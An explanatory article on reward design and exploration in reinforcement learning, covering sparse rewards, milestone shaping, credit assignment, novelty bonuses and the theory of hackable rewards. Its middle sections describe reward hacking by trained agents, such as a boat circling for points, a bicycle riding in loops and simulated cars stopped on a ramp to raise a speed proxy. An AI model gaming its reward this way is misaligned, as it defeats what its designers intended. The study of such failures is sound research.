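# Reward design and exploration in reinforcement learning: why long, multi-stage tasks are hard

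## What are rewards and exploration, and why do long tasks strain both?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a conversation. After it acts, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. It has to learn from rewards alone which of its actions were good, whereas a program in supervised learning is given examples labelled with the right answers. Programs trained by reinforcement learning have surpassed human players at Go and the video game Dota, and developers of large language models use the method to improve their models beyond what they learned from text alone.

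Training of this kind needs a reward that matches what the designers want, and choosing one is called reward design. The agent must also come across that reward, which takes exploration, or trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Both needs are usually manageable on a short task, but on a task with many stages, meeting one starts to make the other harder to meet.

### A key, a door and a goal

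DoorKey, a small grid puzzle that researchers still use as a test, illustrates most of the ideas in this section. It is part of MiniGrid, a collection of test environments. A wall splits a square board into two rooms, and the agent starts in the same room as a key. It must fetch the key, open the door in the wall and reach a goal square. In the version in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent has four actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, and a "use" action that unlocks the door. It picks up the key by stepping onto the key's square.

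A *state* describes the situation at one moment. Here it includes the agent's square, the direction the agent faces, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The agent actually sees only a five-by-five patch in front of it and has to remember the rest, but this matters little here. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a set of probabilities that a neural network computes. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps.

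In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that reaches the goal after *t* steps receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × *t*/*t*max, where *t*max is the step limit. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the reward is 0.91 for success at step 100 and 0.1 for success at the last step. The agent receives no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door. A reward like this, which is zero almost everywhere, is called sparse.

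The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step *t* onwards as

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when a task could go on for ever, and it also favours getting things done quickly. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away from it and 0.84 to an agent 17 steps away. Another way to read the number is as a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step, so that an agent with γ = 0.99 plans as if it had about 100 steps left.

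The *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its current policy. The value of a state therefore depends on what the agent will do next. Standing in front of the door with the key has a high value for an agent that will open the door, but almost none for one that will wander off. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point, that picking up the key has no significance under a policy that never leads to the door. An agent cannot discover that the key is valuable until it has had some success with the steps that follow.

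### How an agent learns from reward, and how it explores

One family of methods learns values. The agent keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return it will get from taking action a in state s, and after each step it compares that estimate with what it has just seen. The gap is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action. The agent raises its estimate if δ is positive, meaning things went better than it predicted, and lowers the estimate if δ is negative. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, replaces q(s′, a′) with the highest estimate among the actions available in s′.

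Suppose every estimate in the grid starts at zero. The first time the agent reaches the goal, only the estimate for the last move rises, because only that move's result differs from its estimate. On the next success, the estimate for the move before it rises a little, because that move now leads somewhere with a positive estimate. In this simplest version, positive estimates spread back one step per success, so on a path of 100 steps the estimate for the first move stays at zero until about the hundredth success. Practical algorithms learn much faster by including rewards from many steps ahead, but their estimates still spread backward from the goal.

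The other family, policy gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly. For each action it took, the agent estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the return was than the average from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The most familiar method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one round of updates can change the policy, so that a lucky or unlucky batch of episodes does not ruin it. The two families overlap, since most policy gradient methods also learn a value function to estimate the advantage.

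Neither kind of learning can start until the first reward arrives. If all rewards so far have been zero and the estimates start at zero, then every δ and every advantage is also zero. An agent in the DoorKey grid that has never reached the goal has therefore learned nothing from its failures, even those in which it nearly succeeded.

By default, an agent first reaches the goal by luck. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes both value-learning and policy gradient methods as taking random actions and reinforcing whatever happens to lead to a reward. A value-learning agent typically picks the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one otherwise. A policy gradient agent draws each action from the probabilities in its policy, which start out close to even.

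Many agents add an entropy term to keep those probabilities from concentrating on a few actions too early. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. The agent receives a small bonus for keeping it high. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses an entropy weight of 0.0003, with returns scaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1. With four actions, choosing evenly would then earn a bonus of about 0.0004 per step. Scaling matters because the right weight depends on how large and how frequent the rewards are. When rewards are sparse, some common ways of rescaling amplify noise until it overwhelms the entropy term and exploration stalls.

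An entropy term makes the agent's behaviour more varied but doesn't direct it toward any particular states. An agent that moves at random explores slowly, because its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps and it often revisits the same places. Novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, are meant to improve on this. Exploration is harder still in the DoorKey grid because, according to *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the action that picks up the key has an effect in only a very few states. The action that opens the door works in exactly one, where the agent holds the key and stands correctly in front of the door.

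### What the designers want and what they pay for

It helps to distinguish the *intended goal*, which is what the designers want, from the *task reward*, which is the number that stands for that goal, and from anything added to the task reward to help the agent learn.

In the grid, the intended goal might be an agent that can deal with locked doors. The task reward is given for reaching the goal square, and is larger the sooner the agent gets there. This is close to the intended goal but not identical, since a bug that let the agent slip through the wall would increase the task reward without the agent having dealt with the door. Much of the theory rests on the *reward hypothesis* of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward. Pignatelli and colleagues adopt it and cite a theorem that,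 under mild conditions, a suitable reward exists for any consistent ranking of behaviours. The theorem does not guarantee that the reward a designer writes down is suitable.

A *shaping reward* is an extra reward that a designer adds to guide the agent. A *milestone reward* is a shaping reward given for completing a stage, such as 0.1 for picking up the key. Adding a shaping reward changes the quantity the agent maximises, and the agent cannot tell which part of the total its designers care about.

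### The arithmetic of stages

Designers add milestone rewards because random behaviour rarely completes a long task. Suppose a task has six stages, and random behaviour completes each stage, once the agent has reached it, with probability 0.1 per episode. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent must complete all six stages by chance in the same episode. The probability of that is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the agent needs a million episodes on average to receive the reward once. At 1,000 steps an episode and twenty steps a second, that is about nineteen months of continuous play, and there is still a 37% chance that the agent won't succeed once in that time.

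Now suppose the agent receives a reward for each stage it completes. It needs about 10 episodes to complete the first stage by luck, then learns it and completes it every time. The second stage takes another 10 episodes, and so on, for a total of about 60. In general, with *n* stages and a chance *p* of completing each by luck, the agent needs about 1/*p*ⁿ episodes if it is rewarded only for completing all the stages, and about *n*/*p* if it is rewarded for each one.

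| Stages | Chance per stage | Episodes until the first reward, if only the end pays | Episodes to learn all stages, if each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 64 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 60 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 120 |

The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, but real stages seldom are. An agent that gets through the first stage slowly may have little time left for the second, which makes the true odds worse. Skills can also carry over, so an agent that has learned to climb one ladder can climb the next more easily.

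The other assumption, fast mastery, is plainly too generous, because neural networks do not learn a skill from one success. But the conclusion holds under much weaker assumptions. If the agent needs 100 successes at each stage and its success rate stays at 0.1 throughout, the total is 6,000 episodes. If it performs each stage it has already learned correctly only 90% of the time, the 60 episodes become about 79. The million episodes, by contrast, are needed just to reach the reward once, before any learning from it. The conclusion does depend on the chance of success at each stage. At 0.5, completing six stages by luck takes 64 episodes, so there is little reason to add anything.

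Salimans and Chen tested the same effect in a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. The agent starts at one end of a row of N states and gets a reward only at the other end. At each state, one action moves it a step forward and the other drops it off the cliff. A random agent needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward, or about a million for N = 20. When Salimans and Chen instead started each episode next to the reward and moved the starting point back as the agent improved, the learning time grew with the square of N. The table above shows growth in proportion to N because it counts episodes, while Salimans and Chen counted steps, and episodes get longer as the starting point moves back. Their experiments with a standard policy gradient method showed both the exponential and the quadratic pattern. They gave no rewards for intermediate steps, so the saving comes from learning the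 task in pieces, and milestone rewards are only one way to arrange that.

### Finding a reward and learning from it

An agent that reaches the goal may still fail to learn from it, because it cannot tell which of its many actions led to the success. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. Pignatelli and colleagues use the key and the door to distinguish it from exploration. Exploration has to produce the first successful episode and keep producing some. Credit assignment then has to determine from those episodes that picking up the key mattered and the forty turns on the spot did not.

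The distinction gives a rough diagnosis for an agent that is not improving. If none of its episodes succeed, it has failed to explore. If some succeed but the success rate stays flat, the fault probably lies in credit assignment. This second diagnosis is uncertain because nobody knows how many successes a given method needs before it starts to learn, which Pignatelli and colleagues list as an open question. Standard methods such as PPO often struggle to get a usable signal from a few isolated successes, and replaying those successes more often during training helps considerably. This suggests that finding the reward is not the only obstacle.

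Sparse and delayed rewards also differ, though the literature often conflates them. A reward is delayed when it comes long after the action that earned it, even if it comes reliably. It is sparse when hardly anything the agent does affects it. The DoorKey grid has both problems. Delay is a problem because most methods use closeness in time as a proxy for cause. They credit the last few steps towards the goal, although almost any agent standing in the open doorway would have managed those.

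Discounting makes delayed rewards even harder to learn from. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 1,000 steps ahead is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. An immediate stray reward of 0.001 outweighs it more than twenty times, and ordinary error in the value estimates may outweigh it too. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this problem. DreamerV3 uses 0.997, at which the same reward is worth about 0.05. But a higher discount factor also makes returns noisier, because they depend more on chance and on the agent's later choices, so it takes more episodes to see the effect of any one action.

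Milestone rewards ease both difficulties. A reward for getting the key is easier to find than a reward for reaching the goal, and it arrives right after the action that earned it.

### Two standard tests

Much of the research on long tasks uses two video games. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps and enemies. The first level has 24 rooms, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*. The first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of these five stages, as in the calculation above. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

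Misleading rewards can be worse than sparse ones. In Pitfall, another Atari game, many actions bring small penalties, such as for running into an enemy, while the treasures are far away, so most algorithms learn to stand still. Uber's *Go-Explore* calls rewards like these *deceptive*, meaning that doing well in the short term teaches the agent the wrong thing.

The second test is the diamond task in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. The player starts with nothing and has to obtain a diamond through a chain of twelve items. Wood from a tree makes planks, planks make sticks and a crafting table, and these make a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe digs stone, which makes a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe digs iron ore, the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and the ingots make the iron pickaxe that can dig a diamond. These steps have to happen in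 order. *SEIHAI* (2021) points out, for example, that an agent cannot dig cobblestone before it has made the wooden pickaxe.

The task became a standard test through the MineRL competitions. The task reward is for the diamond. Because the task is so hard, the organisers added milestone rewards for the items on the way, as they explain in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019). Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, give the full scale, which pays for each item once per episode:

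| Item | Reward | Item | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | Furnace | 32 |
| Planks | 2 | Stone pickaxe | 32 |
| Stick | 4 | Iron ore | 64 |
| Crafting table | 4 | Iron ingot | 128 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | Iron pickaxe | 256 |
| Stone | 16 | Diamond | 1,024 |

Even with eleven milestones, rewards are rare. Hafner and colleagues report in the DreamerV3 paper that experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. At twenty actions a second, that is 24,000 actions, or about one reward per 2,000 actions. (The 2021 competition stopped each episode after 15 minutes, so an agent had to be faster than those players.) Researchers therefore still call the task sparse. The milestones also leave some necessary steps unrewarded. For example, the agent gets a reward only for its first log and has to discover for itself that it needs several.

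Discounting is severe over a task this long. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, say the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and they again use a discount factor of 0.997. At that rate, a diamond 20,000 actions away is worth less than 10⁻²⁶ of its nominal reward, so an agent cannot be learning about chopping wood in its first minutes from the diamond reward.

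### The dilemma

These are all reasons to reward the agent along the way. But the 60 episodes in the calculation also depend on the agent getting better at the task as it gets better at earning the stage rewards. Some versions of MiniGrid let the agent put objects down as well as pick them up. If a designer gives a reward of 0.1 there for every pick-up of the key, twenty pick-ups earn 2 before discounting, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. An agent that stays in the first room, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up, is then maximising the reward the designer wrote. This is called *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal.

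The MineRL organisers chose their reward scale to stop agents from doing well by reliably collecting the early items, according to Kanervisto and colleagues. The scale rewards each item once and rises so steeply that the diamond is worth nearly twice all the other items together. Choosing it took some foresight about how an agent might go wrong, in a game whose stages everyone already knew. With a new task, the designer may not know the stages, let alone how an agent could exploit the rewards for them. A reward given only for finishing the task matches what the designer wants, but on a long task the agent may never find it. The designer can easily add rewards that the agent can find early, though these may not reflect the intended goal.

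## What goes wrong when designers reward intermediate steps?

Designers usually intend a shaping reward as temporary help. They want the agent to fetch the key only because the key opens the door. But the agent maximises total reward, so it also learns the easiest way to earn the shaping reward.

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) lists three desirable properties of an added reward. It should leave the best policy unchanged (invariance), be easy for people to understand (interpretability), and speed up learning (informativeness). A reward of 0.1 for picking up a key is easy to understand and gives the agent early feedback. But it may change the best policy, and designers often skip the arithmetic needed to check.

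### A loop that pays better than the goal

Take a discount factor of 0.99 and a goal worth 1 that lies 20 steps away. Going straight there is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Now return to the agent that earns 0.1 for every pick-up of the key, and suppose it can repeat the pick-up every 4 steps. The first bonus is worth 0.1 × 0.99⁴, the second 0.1 × 0.99⁸, and so on. The whole series adds up to

0.1 × 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 2.4

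Repeating the pick-up for ever is therefore worth about three times as much as reaching the goal. Collecting bonuses for a while and then finishing is also worse than never finishing, because reaching the goal ends the episode. Whenever the agent finishes, it gives up future bonuses still worth 2.4 in exchange for 0.82.

A bonus below about 0.034 would fix this particular case by making the goal the better choice. But the safe size shrinks as the task gets longer, and long tasks are where the agent most needs the help. With the goal 100 steps away, the bonus has to stay below 0.015, and with the goal 500 steps away, it has to stay below 0.0003, which is small enough to be lost in the ordinary errors of a value estimate. A higher discount factor doesn't fix the short task, because it raises the value of the loop's endless bonuses as well as the value of the goal. At 0.997, the goal 20 steps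 away is worth 0.94, but the loop is worth 8.3.

Giving each bonus only once, as the MineRL organisers did, removes the loop. The environment then has to record which bonuses it has given, and the agent needs access to that record. Otherwise, the agent will receive different rewards in situations that look identical to it.

### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known early case is a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998; Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") describes the first half of the problem, staying upright. At each step the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

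Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. They added a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned the reward on the half of each lap when it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

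A straight ride would have earned the reward at every step until it ended at the goal, so circling may not have been the best policy under this reward. But the agent could find circling while it was still learning to steer, and the reward did not penalize it.

Klassen illustrates the mistake with a simple row of states in which every step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. The agent gains 1 on every round trip, so without discounting it can earn far more than 100 by going back and forth. Subtracting 3 for each step back would remove this gain, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

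OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a second case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its laps to hit each one as it came back. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

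DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That fairly describes their effect, but OpenAI had not added them to a more faithful reward. The targets were the only source of reward. If Randløv and Alstrøm had deleted their extra term, their agent would still have had a goal to ride to, but without the targets the CoastRunners agent would have had nothing to learn from. The same mistake can therefore occur in the task reward itself if someone else wrote that reward for another purpose. In this case, the game's designers chose the scoring to entertain people who already understood that they were in a race.

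### Every added stage needs a weight

A designer can check the arithmetic by hand when a task has one bonus and one goal. For a task with eleven milestones, the designer must set eleven weights relative to the final reward. Testing every combination of three values per weight would take 177,147 training runs, so designers guess most of the weights.

The weights also interact. A designer might give the agent a small reward for every step it spends next to the locked door while holding the key, to keep it from wandering off. A reward of *c* per step, collected indefinitely, is worth *c*/(1 − γ), or 100*c* at a discount factor of 0.99. Even 0.01 per step is then worth as much as a goal reward of 1 received immediately. Unlocking the door and walking through would end the per-step reward, and the goal reward would come only later, so the agent does better by standing in front of the door.

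Penalties can go wrong in the same way. If every step carries a penalty of 0.01, an agent that can't yet find the goal faces a total penalty of nearly 1. If the environment has a pit that ends the episode with no further penalty, the agent's best option is to jump in.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) apply this reasoning to the bicycle. If the designer rewards balancing as well as reaching the goal, the balancing rewards can add up to more than the reward for reaching it. If turning towards the goal also risks a fall, an agent that steadily collects rewards by riding in circles has a good reason not to turn. The slides suggest adjusting the relative scale of the two rewards, but call this tricky in practice. There is some evidence for this from a humanoid robot, where *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found ordinary shaping terms considerably more sensitive to their scale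 than potential-based ones, and so harder to tune.

Designers still use rewards with several terms. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, used PPO to train a controller for an autonomous bicycle with a reward that combines balance, speed and steering.

### Better agents can do worse

A designer who sees sensible behaviour from a weak agent may wrongly conclude that the reward's weights are right. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the agent improves. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine pairs of rewards for these environments, each with a "true" reward representing the intended goal and a faulty proxy. Some proxies gave a term the wrong weight. Others replaced one quantity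 with a related one, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. The researchers trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward, mainly varying the size of the neural network by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

In five of the nine cases, optimising the proxy produced a policy with a low true reward. In four of those five, past a certain network size, the agent abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply.

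In the clearest example, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward was for short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down, but it also lengthened the average commute, because people were stuck on the ramp. Testing only the smaller agents would not have revealed this problem.

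Pan and colleagues measured capability in several ways, including network size. When they gave agents in the traffic simulation finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. The two rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward declined, so a short trial run would have ended before the decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar early agreement between proxy and quality in language model training.

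Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have given much warning either. It was positive in most of the environments, often strongly, including some where the agent later exploited the proxy. A correlation reflects only the behaviour in the data used to calculate it, and training moves the agent towards behaviour that was rare or absent in that data.

The five failures out of nine don't measure how often rewards fail in general, because Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be faulty. Some of the verdicts also depend on how one defines the goal. In the diabetes case, agents with larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the true reward was the patient's total cost. In one version of Riverraid, a seemingly odd proxy that rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible did no harm.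 More capable agents survived longer, passed more checkpoints and scored more points, although a few found a bug that let the plane sit still at the start. The experiments do show that good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence of how a stronger one trained on the same reward will behave.

### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies could ever lead an agent astray. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

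J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

Even a harmless-looking milestone reward fails this test. Suppose an agent receives 0.1 the first time it gets the key in each episode and 1 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. Policy A always gets the key and reaches the goal in 46% of episodes. Policy B gets the key in only 50% of episodes but then always reaches the goal. With the bonus, A averages 0.56 per episode and B averages 0.55. Under the task reward alone, A averages 0.46 and B averages 0.50. The two rewards rank A and B in opposite orders, so they are hackable, even though the best policy under both is to get the key and reach the goal in every episode.

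Their central theorem says that, across all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so each reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of these visit counts. If the two directions differ, some small change of policy raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains when considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because these sets still allow small changes in every direction.

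If the set of policies is finite, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that gives equal reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable because it never ranks a worse result above a better one, though it may rank them equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

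The theorem rules out a general guarantee that progress on an imperfect proxy never reduces the true reward, but it does not establish how likely or how large a loss is. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes the strictness, and gets a positive result by comparing only a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

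The theorem also permits shaping rewards that preserve the ranking of policies. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several known shaping failures to rewards that lack the potential-based form.

### How people choose rewards in practice

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. They were confident that 13 used shaping rewards to guide learning, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or for not changing lanes. Such rewards can discourage good driving, for instance when a car should change lanes to keep clear of a pedestrian. They studied eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight explained which part of the reward was the real objective and which part was guidance.

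For nine papers, Knox and colleagues could compare the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. The crash had the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions. This can happen when the car is rewarded for distance covered, if the reward for half a trip is larger than the penalty for a collision.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

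One argument for such lenient penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too large, the agent learns that it is safest never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Leniency is then a temporary aid to learning and not part of the definition of good driving.

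Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the terms until the behaviour was satisfactory. This method catches blatant loops, which may be why Knox and colleagues found none in the driving papers. But it fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train for longer once they have settled on a reward. Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agent is an example of what can happen with longer training.

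Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They also studied the method in experiments with Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

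Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of such rewards by how well the agents trained on them performed. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across discount factors, learning rates and algorithms, and a reward that worked well in one set-up could fail in another. The researchers call a reward *overfit* when it beats an alternative in the set-up where the designer tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of set-ups.

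They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this world, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Of these, 68% overfit their reward, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy wasn't the intended behaviour. The second figure is more worrying because the task had only two stages and the reward consisted of only four numbers.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a misunderstanding of how the algorithm uses rewards. Experts tended to grade each situation by how good it was, but the algorithm adds the grades up over time. Being hungry but not thirsty is halfway to eating, so a middling positive grade seems natural. An agent can collect that grade at every step by staying at the water and drinking, and if the grade is high enough, it has no reason to go and eat.

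### The case for careful shaping

Hand-written shaping rewards also helped train OpenAI Five, one of the field's best-known successes, to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a typical game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's steps, which is comparable to the Minecraft diamond task. The intended goal was to win, but the reward also had terms for events along the way, such as characters dying and the team collecting resources. They report that these terms were important for successful training. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions, and it went on to win 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games.

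The team wrote the reward once, at the start, from members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor tweaks when new versions of Dota came out. Its effort went into the rest of the project. Training lasted ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The team modified the system more than twenty times during training so that it could continue after changes to the game or the code without restarting. It also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including the order in which characters buy items, and restricted play to 17 of the game's 117 characters.

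Shaping was probably safer in Dota than for the bicycle. Resources help a team win, and people who knew the game well could judge roughly how much. Berner and colleagues also subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so two teams that collected resources at the same rate gained nothing by it. The agent trained against current and earlier versions of itself, and an opponent could exploit a team that gathered gold and neglected its base. Throughout training, OpenAI tested the system against amateurs, professionals and professional teams, where a policy that earned its shaping rewards without winning would have been easy to spot.

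## How do novelty bonuses work?

A novelty bonus is a reward that the agent computes from its own experience, and it is larger for less familiar states. Designing one takes much less knowledge of the task than designing the shaping rewards for Dota, which came from people who knew the game well enough to judge which events mattered. In the DoorKey grid, the agent has rarely held the key, so it earns a bonus for picking it up even if the designer never thought about keys. Many papers call such a bonus an *intrinsic reward* or *curiosity*, and call the task reward *extrinsic*.

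### Optimism and counting

The theory comes from problems small enough for an agent to keep a table with an entry for every state. In a chain of *n* states like Salimans and Chen's blind cliff walk, the wrong one of two actions sends the agent back to the start. Random play takes about 2ⁿ steps to reach the reward at the far end, or about a million for 20 states, because each mistake undoes all progress. If the wrong action moved the agent back only one step, random play would take *n*(*n* − 1) steps, or 380 for 20 states.

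An agent can avoid exponentially long exploration by assuming the best about whatever it hasn't tried. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes an agent that keeps a model of its environment and starts by assuming that every action in every state gives the highest possible reward. Once it has tried an action often enough, it replaces the assumption with what it observed. It always follows the best plan under its current model. If the plan earns as much reward as the model predicts, the agent is already doing well. Otherwise, it has run into something it didn't know and corrects the model.

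In the chain, an action taken in a given state always has the same result, so the agent needs to try it only once. A chain of *n* states has 2*n* combinations of state and action, and the agent needs at most *n* steps to reach and try the next untried one. It knows the whole chain after at most 2*n*² steps, or 800 for 20 states and 3,200 for 40. Researchers call this approach *optimism in the face of uncertainty*.

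R-MAX treats an action as either unknown or known. A related algorithm, MBIE-EB, makes the change gradual. It comes from the work of Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. As *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets it out, the agent estimates the reward for each action, adds a bonus, and plans as if the total were the true reward:

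estimated reward + β/√N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. After 4 tries the bonus is half what it was after the first, and after 100 tries it is a tenth. The formula uses a square root because the likely error in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly matches how far the agent may be underestimating an action. Many later methods count only visits to the state, N(s).

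A bonus that shrinks faster loses the guarantee. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in polynomial time, because such algorithms explore too little.

The agent has to plan as well as count visits. It includes future bonuses in its value estimates, so a large bonus at state 15 makes it worth stepping forward from state 1. An agent that compared only the bonuses of neighbouring states would have no reason to cross fourteen familiar ones.

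"Polynomial time" has an exact meaning here. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) defines an algorithm's sample complexity as the number of steps at which its policy is more than ε worse than the best one. An efficient algorithm keeps that number, with high probability, below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and the inverse of the permitted chance of failure. For R-MAX, *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a bound that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

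S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

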